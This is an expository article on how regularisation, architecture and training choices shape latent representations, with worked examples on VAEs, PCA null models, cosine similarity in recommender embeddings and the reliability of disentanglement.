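# Inductive biases, regularisation and the interpretability of latent representations

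## Latent representations and what shapes them

A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into internal lists of numbers and computes its output from them. Such a list is called the input's latent representation, or latent vector, and the latent space is the set of all possible latent vectors. Moran and Aragam (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, compare these numbers to the factors of classical statistics. In a model of gene activity, one number might represent a biological process that affects many genes; in a model of images, one might represent style and another content.

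Researchers study latent spaces to find out what a network has learned from its data. Similar inputs often lie close together, categories form clusters, and some quantities vary along lines or circles. These patterns are hard to interpret because many different arrangements of the latent space can produce exactly the same outputs. A cluster or an axis may come from the data, but it may also come from a penalty in the training objective, the network's architecture, its random starting weights or the method used to visualise the space.

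### Encoder, decoder and latent vector

*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) uses a set of images simple enough to reason about by hand. Each shows one soft-edged blob on a black canvas, and only the blob's horizontal and vertical positions vary. At 64 by 64 pixels, such an image would be a list of 4,096 numbers, though two numbers are enough to specify it.

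An encoder maps the image to a latent vector, here ideally of length two, and a decoder maps that vector back to an image. Together they form an autoencoder, and training adjusts both until the output image matches the input. This task doesn't require the two latent numbers to be the blob's horizontal and vertical positions. The encoder could store double the horizontal position, the positions along the two diagonals, or a scrambled code, and a flexible enough decoder could still reproduce the image.

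### Inductive bias and regularisation

An inductive bias decides between these solutions when the data do not. The term covers anything other than the training data that makes a learner prefer one solution to another that fits equally well. Gordon and desJardins quote Mitchell's 1980 definition, which is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples.

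Convolution is the textbook example of a bias built into an architecture. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every place in an image, so shifting the input shifts the response. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls this a restriction bias, because the architecture rules out other solutions, and contrasts it with soft biases, which favour some solutions but leave all of them available. Soft biases can be just as strong in practice. Wilson cites a finding that trained vision transformers, which have no built-in rule about shifts, can follow shifts more faithfully than convolutional networks, where sampling effects make the rule inexact. Even a model with few built-in biases must have some, and *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) gives the reason: by the no-free-lunch theorem, a learner needs some set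 of preferences over functions to generalise at all.

Explicit regularisation is a penalty or noise that the designer adds to training to favour some solutions. The most common penalty is weight decay, which adds $\lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the training error, where $\theta$ is the list of the network's weights and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Plain gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and with weight decay it also shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step.

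A model with two weights shows how weight decay affects which solution training finds. The model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and its only training example has $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and target 2. Every pair of weights that sums to 2 fits perfectly, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3). Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 2, 4 and 34 for these pairs, so a weak penalty leads to a solution very close to (1, 1).

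Implicit regularisation is a preference that comes from the optimiser, the starting weights or the architecture, without an explicit penalty. If the same model trains without weight decay from (0, 0), every step changes both weights by the same amount because the two inputs are equal, and training again ends at (1, 1). If it starts from (3, 0), it ends at (2.5, −0.5), which fits just as well. *Direction Matters* (2020) gives the general rule for linear regression. Each step is a combination of the training inputs, so gradient descent never moves in a direction orthogonal to all of them, and it reaches the perfect fit closest to where it began. Any part of the random starting weights that lies in those orthogonal directions remains after training. We cannot tell from the final weights (1, 1) alone whether a penalty or the starting point produced them.

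It is less clear how far this rule applies to real networks. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) analyses networks of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. In these networks, gradient descent finds exactly the perfect fit with the smallest weights when the input features are exactly orthogonal, but only approximates it in the high-dimensional settings that the paper analyses.

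Some implicit preferences do translate into a penalty. Stopping gradient descent early in linear regression is one: stopping at step $t$ gives the same weights as training to the end with a quadratic weight penalty. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance $s$, and with step size $\eta$, the strength of that penalty is

$$\frac{s}{(1-\eta s)^{-t} - 1},$$

which falls to zero as training goes on. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, recovered this penalty on synthetic data with ten features. They computed the gradient of the training error at the weights where training stopped, and looked for the penalty whose own gradient would cancel it. One trained model gave too few equations to fix the whole penalty, so they combined models trained on several datasets. They had less luck with dropout, a form of noise that switches off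 random units during training. A weight penalty fitted to networks trained with dropout accounted for little of what the noise did, and retraining with the penalty in place of dropout did not reproduce the original test performance. So "it acts like weight decay" is a claim to check for each technique, and for dropout in deep networks it is at best a partial description.

### Identifiability

A property of a latent space is identifiable if, under the model's assumptions, it is the same in every solution that fits the data equally well. An indeterminacy is a change to the latent space, such as a rotation or a rescaling, that leaves the model's outputs unchanged.

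Take two independent latent coordinates $z_1$ and $z_2$, each with a standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and rotate them by 45 degrees:

$$u = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad v = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

Each new coordinate has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, which means they are independent, because they are jointly Gaussian. So $u$ and $v$ are independent standard Gaussians, with the same joint distribution as $z_1$ and $z_2$. The density also shows this, since it depends only on $z_1^2 + z_2^2$, which equals $u^2 + v^2$. In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) compare the distribution to a ball, which looks the same however you turn it.

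The new coordinates nevertheless have different meanings. If $z_1$ was the blob's horizontal position and $z_2$ its vertical position, then changing $v$ alone moves the blob diagonally. A decoder that first computes $z_1 = (u+v)/\sqrt 2$ and $z_2 = (v-u)/\sqrt 2$, then applies the old decoder, draws identical images, so more images of the same kind would not help choose between the two models. Moran and Aragam give the argument for any number of coordinates and any rotation. An impossibility theorem about separating the factors of unlabelled data extends it to nonlinear models.

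Mixed coordinates matter most when someone wants to change one of them. Zheng and colleagues imagine a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If one latent coordinate mixes the positions of the cup and the knife, changing it moves both, even though the representation as a whole contains all the information about the scene.

In probabilistic PCA, a simple linear model, the latent coordinates are determined except for rotation. In general deep models, according to *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025), the indeterminacies include every smooth, invertible warping of the latent space, because the decoder can compensate for the warping. Neither the axes nor the distances between points are then fixed.

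Assumptions that a rotation would violate can remove the freedom to rotate the latent coordinates. Moran and Aragam list several for linear models. One is that the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, so their joint distribution has no rotational symmetry. Another is that each factor has at least two observed features that depend on it alone. Zheng and colleagues assume instead that no two latent coordinates affect exactly the same set of observed variables. A rotation that mixes two coordinates makes each of them affect both sets, so the right rotation is the one with the fewest dependencies between latent coordinates and observed variables. The blob images fail this condition because horizontal and vertical movement change the same pixels. An identifiability theorem is useful only to the extent that its assumptions hold for the data, and often the data cannot confirm that they do.

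### The loss of a variational autoencoder

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), whose training objective contains a penalty on the latent space itself. For each input $x$ the encoder produces a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for every latent coordinate $j$, and the latent vector $z$ is a random draw from that distribution, $q(z|x)$. Training minimises

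$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] \;+\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term, the reconstruction error, is low when the decoder, given $z$, assigns a high probability $p(x|z)$ to the actual input. On its own, this term favours narrow distributions placed far apart, so that the decoder never confuses two inputs. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes the result as a "fractured" latent space, in which neighbouring points need not decode to similar images.

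The second term is the KL penalty, which measures how far the encoder's distribution lies from a fixed prior $p(z)$, usually independent standard Gaussians. In that case it has a simple form:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac12 \sum_j \big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\big).$$

A coordinate incurs no penalty if it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every input, but then it carries no information. The penalty is about 3.8 for a precise code with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1, and about 0.8 for a vaguer one with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The weight $\beta$ controls how much precision is given up to reduce the penalty. Kingma and Welling's original loss has $\beta = 1$; the β-VAE makes it adjustable, usually above 1.

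Burgess and colleagues explain why this penalty should put similar inputs next to each other. The penalty makes the distributions of different inputs overlap, so the decoder sometimes receives a vector that fits another input better. This adds little reconstruction error if the two inputs look alike, so the loss is lowest when similar-looking inputs are neighbours. On the blob images, their network with $\beta = 1$ spread the two positions over four latent coordinates, and in some places a small step made the blob jump or produced two blobs. With $\beta = 150$, the network used two coordinates, and small steps always gave small movements. This is a single illustrative comparison, but both runs used the same images, so the data alone cannot explain the smoother geometry.

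### Principal component analysis and null models

Latent spaces usually have too many dimensions to plot, and principal component analysis (PCA) is one of the most widely used ways of reducing them. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are the leading eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix. Plotting the data along the first two keeps as much of the variance as a flat projection can.

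*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains that a linear autoencoder trained on squared error recovers the same subspace as PCA. The training does not fix the coordinates within that subspace, whereas PCA fixes them by requiring orthogonal axes ordered by variance. The process that generated the data need not satisfy either requirement. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, warn that PCA can miss structure that exists and show structure that does not. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) gives an example of missed structure, using data with a hidden direction that a linear autoencoder does not detect.

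An artefact is apparent structure that an observer wrongly credits to what the model learned, when the method, the penalty or chance produced it. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) gives an example. Researchers had applied PCA to the path that a network's weights take during training, and found that two components captured most of the variance. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein showed that the same is true of a pure random walk, in which each step is independent noise. For long walks in very many dimensions, the share of variance on component $k$ is $6/(\pi^2k^2)$, or 61% on the first component and 15% on the second. Two dominant components therefore do not by themselves show that training happens in a small, orderly subspace. When the walk's components are plotted against each other, they trace smooth, looping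 Lissajous curves. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the predicted curves. In real training runs, including that of a large image classifier, the variances resembled those of a random walk with drift.

The random walk serves here as a null model, a comparison built to lack the structure of interest. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a famous null in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis returned regions that apparently responded to emotion. For neural networks, the paper recommends several nulls that are easy to build, including a random rotation of the representation and the same architecture with random weights.

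Beating a null model is necessary but does not show what the coordinates mean. Upright and rotated latent spaces for the blob images would both look far more orderly than a random network's, and the comparison would give no reason to prefer either.

### Four claims about a latent space

The weakest claim people make about latent representations is that inputs with nearby latent vectors resemble each other. This was true of the blob network with $\beta = 150$, but true only in some regions of the latent space for the one with $\beta = 1$.

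Even if similar inputs lie close together in the latent space, distances in that space may not be meaningful. For instance, doubling the distance between two blobs on the canvas may not double the distance between their latent points. A smooth but uneven stretch of the space changes relative distances while keeping close points close, and a deep decoder can compensate for it. Retraining the model from a new random start is a first check, because a distance that changes between runs was not fixed by the data. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that the data fixed the distance, because the shared penalty and architecture could also produce it.

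The claim that axes are meaningful is that a single coordinate follows a single factor. The 45-degree rotation preserves every distance and defeats it. Here the random-rotation null is useful: if the coordinates look just as interpretable after a random rotation, the original axes had no special status. (The ordering by strength is a rough one. Stretching a single coordinate changes distances and leaves that coordinate's meaning alone.)

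Finally, people claim that the model uses the structure, meaning that its later computations depend on it. Many studies support this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the latent vectors, but a probe can detect a property that no later computation depends on. The direct test is a causal intervention, which changes the internal value and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the interpretation predicts. Interventions can mislead too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects cases in which removing a component changed nothing because a redundant pathway compensated, and others in which editing part of the representation activated an alternate pathway and made a wrong interpretation look right.

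## How the penalty sets the similarities in a recommender model

A recommender system predicts what a person will choose from records of what many people have chosen before. Many of these systems learn a latent vector for every user and every item, and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the two vectors. Afterwards, people often reuse the item vectors to find items that resemble each other. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

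$$\cos(b, b') = \frac{b \cdot b'}{\lVert b\rVert\,\lVert b'\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones, whatever their lengths. Rotating the latent space preserves every angle, so it doesn't change the cosine similarity, but stretching a single coordinate can. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) examined when training allows such stretching, using linear models because these have exact solutions.

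### One model, two penalties

The data form a matrix $X$ with a row for each of $n$ users and a column for each of $p$ items. The model is

$$X \approx XAB^\top,$$

where $A$ and $B$ each have $p$ rows and $k$ columns, and $k$ is the number of latent dimensions. Row $i$ of $B$ is the vector of item $i$. A user's vector is a row of $XA$, which adds up the rows of $A$ for the items that the user has consumed.

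Steck and colleagues compare two common training objectives. Writing $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ for the sum of a matrix's squared entries, they are

$$\text{(1)}\quad \min_{A,B}\ \lVert X - XAB^\top\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert AB^\top\rVert^2$$

$$\text{(2)}\quad \min_{A,B}\ \lVert X - XAB^\top\rVert^2 + \lambda\big(\lVert XA\rVert^2 + \lVert B\rVert^2\big).$$

Objective (1) penalises the product $AB^\top$, which maps a user's history to predicted scores. In a linear model this has the same effect as dropout on the inputs. Objective (2) penalises the user vectors and the item vectors separately, much as weight decay does in a deep network. Steck and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which (1) predicted held-out data better, which is a practical reason to prefer it.

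Now multiply each latent dimension of $A$ by some positive number and divide the same dimension of $B$ by it. In matrix form, $A$ becomes $AD$ and $B$ becomes $BD^{-1}$, where $D$ is diagonal. The product doesn't change, because $AD\,D^{-1}B^\top = AB^\top$. Objective (1) depends on $A$ and $B$ only through that product, so every choice of $D$ gives an equally good solution with the same predictions. The cosines between items do change. Here are two items and one user under three choices of $D$:

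| Version | Item 1 | Item 2 | User | Predicted scores | Cosine between items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (3, 1) | 4 and 2 | 0 |
| First item coordinate doubled | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | (1.5, 1) | 4 and 2 | 0.6 |
| Second item coordinate doubled | (1, 2) | (1, −2) | (3, 0.5) | 4 and 2 | −0.6 |

The user never sees a difference, yet the two items are unrelated, similar or opposed depending on the version.

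Objective (2) rules out this rescaling. Suppose that in some latent dimension the squared user coordinates sum to $P^2$ and the squared item coordinates to $Q^2$. Multiplying the item coordinates by $c$ and dividing the user coordinates by $c$ gives a penalty of $P^2/c^2 + c^2Q^2$, which is smallest when $c^2 = P/Q$. Both sides then contribute equally, and any further rescaling increases the penalty. The solution is therefore unique apart from rotations, which don't change the cosines, so the cosines are unique.

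### Items similar only to themselves

The oddest case comes when the model has as many latent dimensions as items ($k = p$). The exact solution of objective (1) uses the singular value decomposition of $X$, which splits the data into orthogonal directions, much as PCA does, and gives each direction $i$ a strength $\sigma_i$, its singular value. If the columns of $V$ are these directions, then

$$AB^\top = V\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{1}{1+\lambda/\sigma_i^2}\right)V^\top.$$

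The diagonal matrix in the middle can go into either $A$ or $B$. If all of it goes into $A$, then $B = V$, whose rows have length 1 and lie at right angles. Every item then has cosine 0 with every other item, a result that Steck and colleagues call "bizarre". If it all goes into $B$, the similarities between users are exactly those of the raw data, with no smoothing from the model.

Suppose a catalogue has two films, and 42 people have watched both, 16 only the first and 16 only the second. Each film then has 58 viewers, and the cosine between the two columns of raw data is 42/58, or 0.72. The singular values are 10 and 4, and the rows of $V$ are $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, which are the item vectors from the table at unit length. So one optimal model gives the films a cosine of 0, even though they have largely the same audience. Other optimal models make identical predictions, but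 their cosines can take any value strictly between −1 and 1.

Steck and colleagues ran a simulation to study models with far fewer dimensions than items, as real models have. They used simulated data because they knew of no good metric for semantic similarity, and simulation let them decide in advance which items belonged together. They assigned 1,000 items at random to 5 clusters, made some items much more popular than others, and had 20,000 users pick items according to random preferences among the clusters. They then fitted both objectives with 50 latent dimensions and plotted the cosines between all pairs of items, sorted by cluster. Three plots show one solution of objective (1) under different rescalings, none of them extreme, and a fourth shows a solution of objective (2). Steck and colleagues describe the resulting similarities as "vastly different". The simulation is good evidence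 that the scaling matters at realistic rank, but it doesn't show which scaling is best, because they report no score for how well each plot recovers the clusters.

### Why a unique answer can still be wrong

It would be natural to conclude that one should use objective (2) and trust its cosines. But its unique answer depends on $\lambda$. In the exact solution, the item coordinates along direction $i$ are proportional to $\sqrt{\sigma_i - \lambda}$, and the direction disappears once $\lambda$ reaches $\sigma_i$. For the two films this gives a cosine of

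$$\frac{(10-\lambda)-(4-\lambda)}{(10-\lambda)+(4-\lambda)} = \frac{6}{14-2\lambda}.$$

That is about 0.43 for a very weak penalty, 0.5 at $\lambda = 1$, 0.75 at $\lambda = 3$ and 1 at $\lambda = 4$, all for the same audience. Unlike $D$, the penalty strength affects the predictions, so one could choose it by accuracy on held-out data. But the value that best predicts viewing would only by coincidence also give the cosines that best match people's sense of which films are alike. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the unique scaling is a good one.

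Evidence from word embeddings, which are latent vectors for words, suggests that making cosines unique helps only sometimes. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, studied GloVe and word2vec, two methods whose objectives also depend only on a product of two matrices. They transformed published vectors to satisfy a mathematically convenient constraint that makes the cosines unique but does not refer to meaning. They then measured how well the cosines' ranking of word pairs matched human similarity ratings. The rank correlation rose in three of four comparisons, for instance from 0.601 to 0.641 for GloVe on one test set, but fell from 0.700 to 0.645 for word2vec on the same set.

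Another remedy is to compare predictions instead of latent vectors. Steck and colleagues suggest using each row of $XAB^\top$ as a user's vector, and one can likewise use each column as an item's vector. These vectors are the same for every $D$, but they still depend on the penalty. With objective (1), the cosine between the two films is 0.72 when $\lambda$ is close to 0 and 0.90 when $\lambda$ is 16.

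### Training on normalised vectors

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the mathematics but attributes the problem to the training objective. If a model is trained on unrestricted dot products, training doesn't determine the cosine similarities. Rescaling every vector to length 1 afterwards doesn't help, because the cosine already ignores length. Bouhsine proposes requiring unit length during training. On unit vectors, one minus the cosine equals half the squared Euclidean distance, so both measures give the same nearest neighbours. Steck and colleagues had already suggested training with cosine similarity, so the disagreement is mostly about how much this remedy achieves.

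Bouhsine argues that any rescaling $D$ other than the identity would push at least one item vector off the unit sphere, but the two items from the table, $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, are a counterexample. Multiplying the first coordinate by $\sqrt{1.5}$ and the second by $\sqrt{0.5}$ keeps both squared lengths at 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 but changes the cosine from 0 to 0.5. Bouhsine's proof assumes that a vector can keep its length only if it has no weight on the stretched coordinates, but shrinking one coordinate can offset stretching another.

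How much this matters depends on the number of items. Each item adds an equation that $D$ must satisfy, and if $D$ is diagonal with $k$ entries, $k$ items in general position are enough to force it to be the identity. But $D$ need not be diagonal. Carrington and colleagues point out, for word embeddings, that any invertible matrix can go between the two factors. Leaving out rotations, such a matrix has $k(k+1)/2$ free numbers, or 1,275 at rank 50. The 1,000 items in Steck and colleagues' simulation would supply only 1,000 equations, so a family of changes with at least 275 dimensions would keep every item at unit length and still alter the cosines. More than 1,275 items in general position would remove this freedom, and so might normalising the user vectors as well, as many contrastive methods do. So although Bouhsine's proof fails, its conclusion holds for a large catalogue.

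Normalising vectors discards their length, which carries useful information in recommendation. *Unifying Graph Convolution and Contrastive Learning in Collaborative Filtering* (2024) compared cosine similarity and dot product for both training and ranking on two datasets. Training with cosine similarity and ranking items by dot product worked best, which the paper attributes to length reflecting popularity. Feng and Watanabe (2026), in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, likewise found that normalising only one side of the user–item comparison worked better than normalising both.

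*Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations* (Nielsen, 2026) shows that the cosine between two label vectors in a softmax classifier is not guaranteed to reflect the model's behaviour, even if the vectors' lengths are fixed. Softmax classifiers include most image classifiers and language models. Such a model has a vector for every label or word, scores each by its dot product with the input's representation, and turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Adding the same vector to every label vector changes all the scores equally, so the probabilities stay the same, but the cosines can change. For example, labels at (1, 0) and (0, 1) have cosine 0. Subtracting (0.5, 0.5) from all label vectors makes the cosine −1, while subtracting (2, −1) instead makes it 1. Centring the label vectors removes this ambiguity, but two labels with a low cosine can still both be likely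 for the same inputs.

The information that cosine similarities carry depends on the output rule. *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us* (Nielsen and Grivas, 2026) proves that in a sigmoid classifier, which decides on each label separately, the cosines between all pairs of label vectors determine which combinations of labels the model can produce. In a softmax classifier, the cosines between differences of label vectors determine which rankings of labels are possible.

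### Where training actually ends up

The analysis so far concerns which solutions tie, but training arrives at one of them, and not necessarily at random. Carrington and colleagues applied 1,000 random rescalings to GloVe vectors and scored each version against human ratings. The scores varied widely, and the original vectors came out near the top. Some of the random versions did badly because a factor close to zero effectively deletes a coordinate. Still, the result suggests that GloVe's training arrives at a better scaling than an arbitrary one, as would happen if training implicitly favoured some of the tied solutions.

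The same caution applies to deep networks. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) transformed the last hidden layer of a small image classifier by an invertible matrix and adjusted the next layer's weights to cancel the effect, so every prediction stayed the same. A matrix that stretched some directions 20 times as much as others changed the nearest neighbour of about 37% of images. Cain chose these distortions by hand, so the experiment shows how much the geometry can change without affecting the output, but not how much it changes between ordinary training runs.

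In *On the instability of embeddings for recommender systems*, Gabbolini, D'Amico and colleagues (2021) measured how much an item's nearest neighbours in matrix factorisation depend on the random starting vectors. They trained each model ten times on the same data in the same order, changing only those vectors, and compared each item's ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. For the most stable of the three standard methods, the average overlap between runs (shared neighbours divided by all neighbours in either list) ranged from 0.45 to 0.73 across five datasets, or roughly six to eight shared neighbours out of ten.

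The freedom to rescale can't explain the differences between runs, because these models penalised user and item vectors separately and their recommendations changed too. Gabbolini and colleagues attribute the differences to rare items, which receive few updates and so keep much of their random initial values. In line with this, popular items were more stable. The uniqueness result for objective (2) applies only to its exact minimum, so it doesn't cover a model that uses a different loss and stops training early.

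Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026), in *Link Prediction or Perdition*, found a similar pattern in knowledge graph embeddings, which represent facts such as "France has capital Paris" with vectors for the entities and relations. Neighbourhoods varied greatly from one random seed to the next, even among models with good and nearly equal overall scores. Changing only the starting values, only the order of the training data or only the dropout noise caused about as much instability as changing everything together.

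Gabbolini and colleagues made the neighbourhoods more stable by building each item's vector partly from the vectors of its neighbours in the raw data. For the method above, overlap rose to between 0.55 and 0.93. Because every run used the same precomputed list of similar items, some of the added agreement comes from that list and would appear even if the list were a poor guide to similarity.

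## Separated factors in variational autoencoders

Rotating the latent space leaves a VAE's standard Gaussian prior unchanged, so the prior favours no particular set of axes. Yet VAEs trained on unlabelled pictures of simple scenes often have one latent coordinate that controls an object's position, another its size and another its colour. A representation is called disentangled when each coordinate follows one underlying factor. In 2018, Burgess and colleagues wrote that it was still unknown why the β-VAE's factors lined up with the axes.

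Most of the evidence comes from rendered images, because whoever renders an image knows its factors. The dSprites data set contains flat white shapes that vary in outline, size, orientation and position. Shapes3D shows a solid object in a coloured room, and Cars3D shows car models from different viewpoints. The VAE trains on the images alone, and researchers use the known factors afterwards to check what each latent coordinate does.

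### An impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) that no method can recover the factors from unlabelled data in every case. If $z$ consists of at least two independent true factors, there are infinitely many invertible maps $f$ from the latent space to itself such that $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, but almost everywhere every coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every coordinate of $z$.

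The proof builds these maps from a rotation. It replaces each factor with its quantile, which is uniform between 0 and 1, and then converts the quantile to the matching value of a standard Gaussian. The joint distribution of the factors is now the same in every direction, so an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries can mix them all without changing it. Undoing the two conversions then returns each coordinate to its original distribution.

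Suppose a blob's horizontal and vertical positions are both uniform between 0 and 1. The point (0.84, 0.50) becomes (1, 0) on the Gaussian scale. The 45-degree rotation turns it into (0.71, 0.71), and converting back gives (0.76, 0.76). If the blob moves only vertically, to (0.84, 0.84), the same steps give (0.50, 0.92). Changing one factor has changed both new coordinates, but over the whole data set the new coordinates are still independent and uniform. As with the Gaussian rotation, a decoder can undo $f$, so we can't tell from the images which pair of coordinates is the true one.

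The uniform distribution matters here because it isn't rotationally symmetric. Independent non-Gaussian factors are identifiable in a linear model, but this guarantee doesn't hold for a nonlinear decoder, which can compensate for a transformation that bends the coordinates, rotates them and bends them again.

Training may still find the separated factors despite the theorem. The theorem covers arbitrary data sources, and real ones may have structure that distinguishes the true factors from the scrambled ones. It also compares two models only by the distributions of images they produce. A scrambled decoder may be harder for a network to learn, or may have a higher training loss, and then training would favour the separated solution. But Locatello and colleagues stress that this requires both a bias in the model and data that suits that bias. A preference for certain axes helps only if the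 true factors lie along them.

### Scoring disentanglement

Researchers have not agreed on a single definition of disentanglement and have proposed several scores for it. They compute some of these scores by holding one factor fixed. For the FactorVAE score, the researcher takes a batch of images that share one factor, such as size, while everything else varies, and finds the latent coordinate that varies least relative to its usual spread. A simple classifier then predicts the fixed factor from the index of that coordinate, and its accuracy is the score. The BetaVAE score is similar but uses a linear classifier on the differences between the latent codes of paired images.

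Other scores start from a table of how strongly each coordinate relates to each factor. The mutual information gap, or MIG, uses mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Writing $w_k$ for the factors, $r_j$ for the coordinates and $j_k$ for the coordinate most informative about factor $k$, it is

$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(r_{j_k};w_k)-\max_{j\neq j_k}I(r_j;w_k)}{H(w_k)},$$

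where the entropy $H(w_k)$ is the most that any coordinate could reveal about the factor. The MIG is 1 if a single coordinate determines each factor and no other coordinate reveals anything about it. It is 0 for the blob's positions after a 45-degree rotation, because both coordinates then reveal the same amount about each position. The SAP score replaces mutual information with prediction accuracy. DCI Disentanglement trains decision trees to predict the factors and measures how far each coordinate's usefulness concentrates on a single one.

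Modularity also measures whether each coordinate depends on only one factor, but unlike the MIG, it doesn't penalise several coordinates for following the same factor. If two coordinates both encoded size and nothing else, they would have perfect modularity, but the MIG for size would be 0. In Locatello and colleagues' experiments, modularity was the only score not generally correlated with the others. Their extended study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), found systematic differences between scores, caused both by their definitions and by how they estimate the relation between coordinates and factors. A claim that a model is disentangled therefore needs to specify which score was used.

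### Twelve thousand trained models

To test how well VAEs separate factors in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained six variants on seven data sets. They used six penalty strengths for each variant and 50 random seeds for each setting, for a total of 12,600 models. The architecture and optimiser were the same for all models.

All six variants add to the standard VAE loss or reweight it. The β-VAE scales the KL penalty, and AnnealedVAE gradually lets more information through during training. FactorVAE (the training method, not the score of the same name) and β-TCVAE penalise the total correlation, a measure of how far the latent coordinates are from independent. DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II penalise correlations between coordinates directly.

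The variants' scores overlapped heavily. In a regression, the training objective alone explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, averaged over metrics and data sets. The objective and the penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A lucky seed with a poor penalty strength often beat an unlucky seed with a good one. A wider range of penalty strengths would probably have increased the share explained by strength. Even so, two runs with identical settings but different seeds can produce very different axes.

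This matters because one can't tell which runs are good. Computing a disentanglement score takes many labelled images or control over the factors, and someone who needs unsupervised learning has neither. Locatello and colleagues tried to predict the scores from quantities available without labels, including the reconstruction error, the KL penalty and the total correlation, and found no dependable pattern.

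They also tried choosing the settings on one data set and using them on another. In each trial, they picked the best setting for one seed, score and data set, and compared it with a randomly selected model. The table shows how often the chosen setting did at least as well.

| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Ties count as successes, so choosing at random would succeed slightly more than 50% of the time. Knowing the best setting for one data set and one score therefore helps very little on a new data set with a different score.

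The penalties in most of these methods decorrelate the sampled latent vectors, which include the encoder's noise, but researchers usually use the encoder's means as the representation. As the penalty grew stronger, the sampled coordinates generally became less correlated, but the means became more correlated. DIP-VAE-I was the exception because its penalty acts on the means.

The encoder's noise can hide a correlation between the means of latent coordinates. Suppose two coordinates carry almost no information, and their means have variance 0.01 and covariance 0.009, which gives a correlation of 0.9. If the encoder adds independent noise of variance 0.99 to each, the sampled coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.009. A strong KL penalty pushes uninformative coordinates towards this state, so some of the correlation between means may involve coordinates that the decoder barely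 uses.

Locatello and colleagues also tested a common argument for disentanglement, that it lets later models learn from fewer examples. They trained classifiers to predict the factors from the latent vectors, and divided the accuracy with 100 examples by the accuracy with 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores didn't reliably have a higher ratio. Few of the models were well disentangled, though, so the experiment can't rule out a benefit from representations that separate the factors cleanly.

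### How the encoder's noise chooses the axes

The large study found that disentanglement was unreliable, but VAEs often separated the factors far better than random axes would. In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019) traced this preference for particular axes to a shortcut in how people implement VAEs.

If the encoder could output any Gaussian distribution, rotating the latent space would not change the loss. The decoder could undo the rotation, and the KL penalty would stay the same because the prior is isotropic.

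In practice, the encoder outputs only a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate, so its noise is independent across coordinates and has a diagonal covariance matrix. Suppose the noise has variance 0.01 in one coordinate and 0.09 in another. After a 45-degree rotation, both variances are 0.05 and the covariance is −0.04, which a diagonal matrix can't express. The rotated model would have to use different noise, usually at a higher loss. Designers chose the diagonal form mainly because it makes computation easy, which is why the title includes "by accident".

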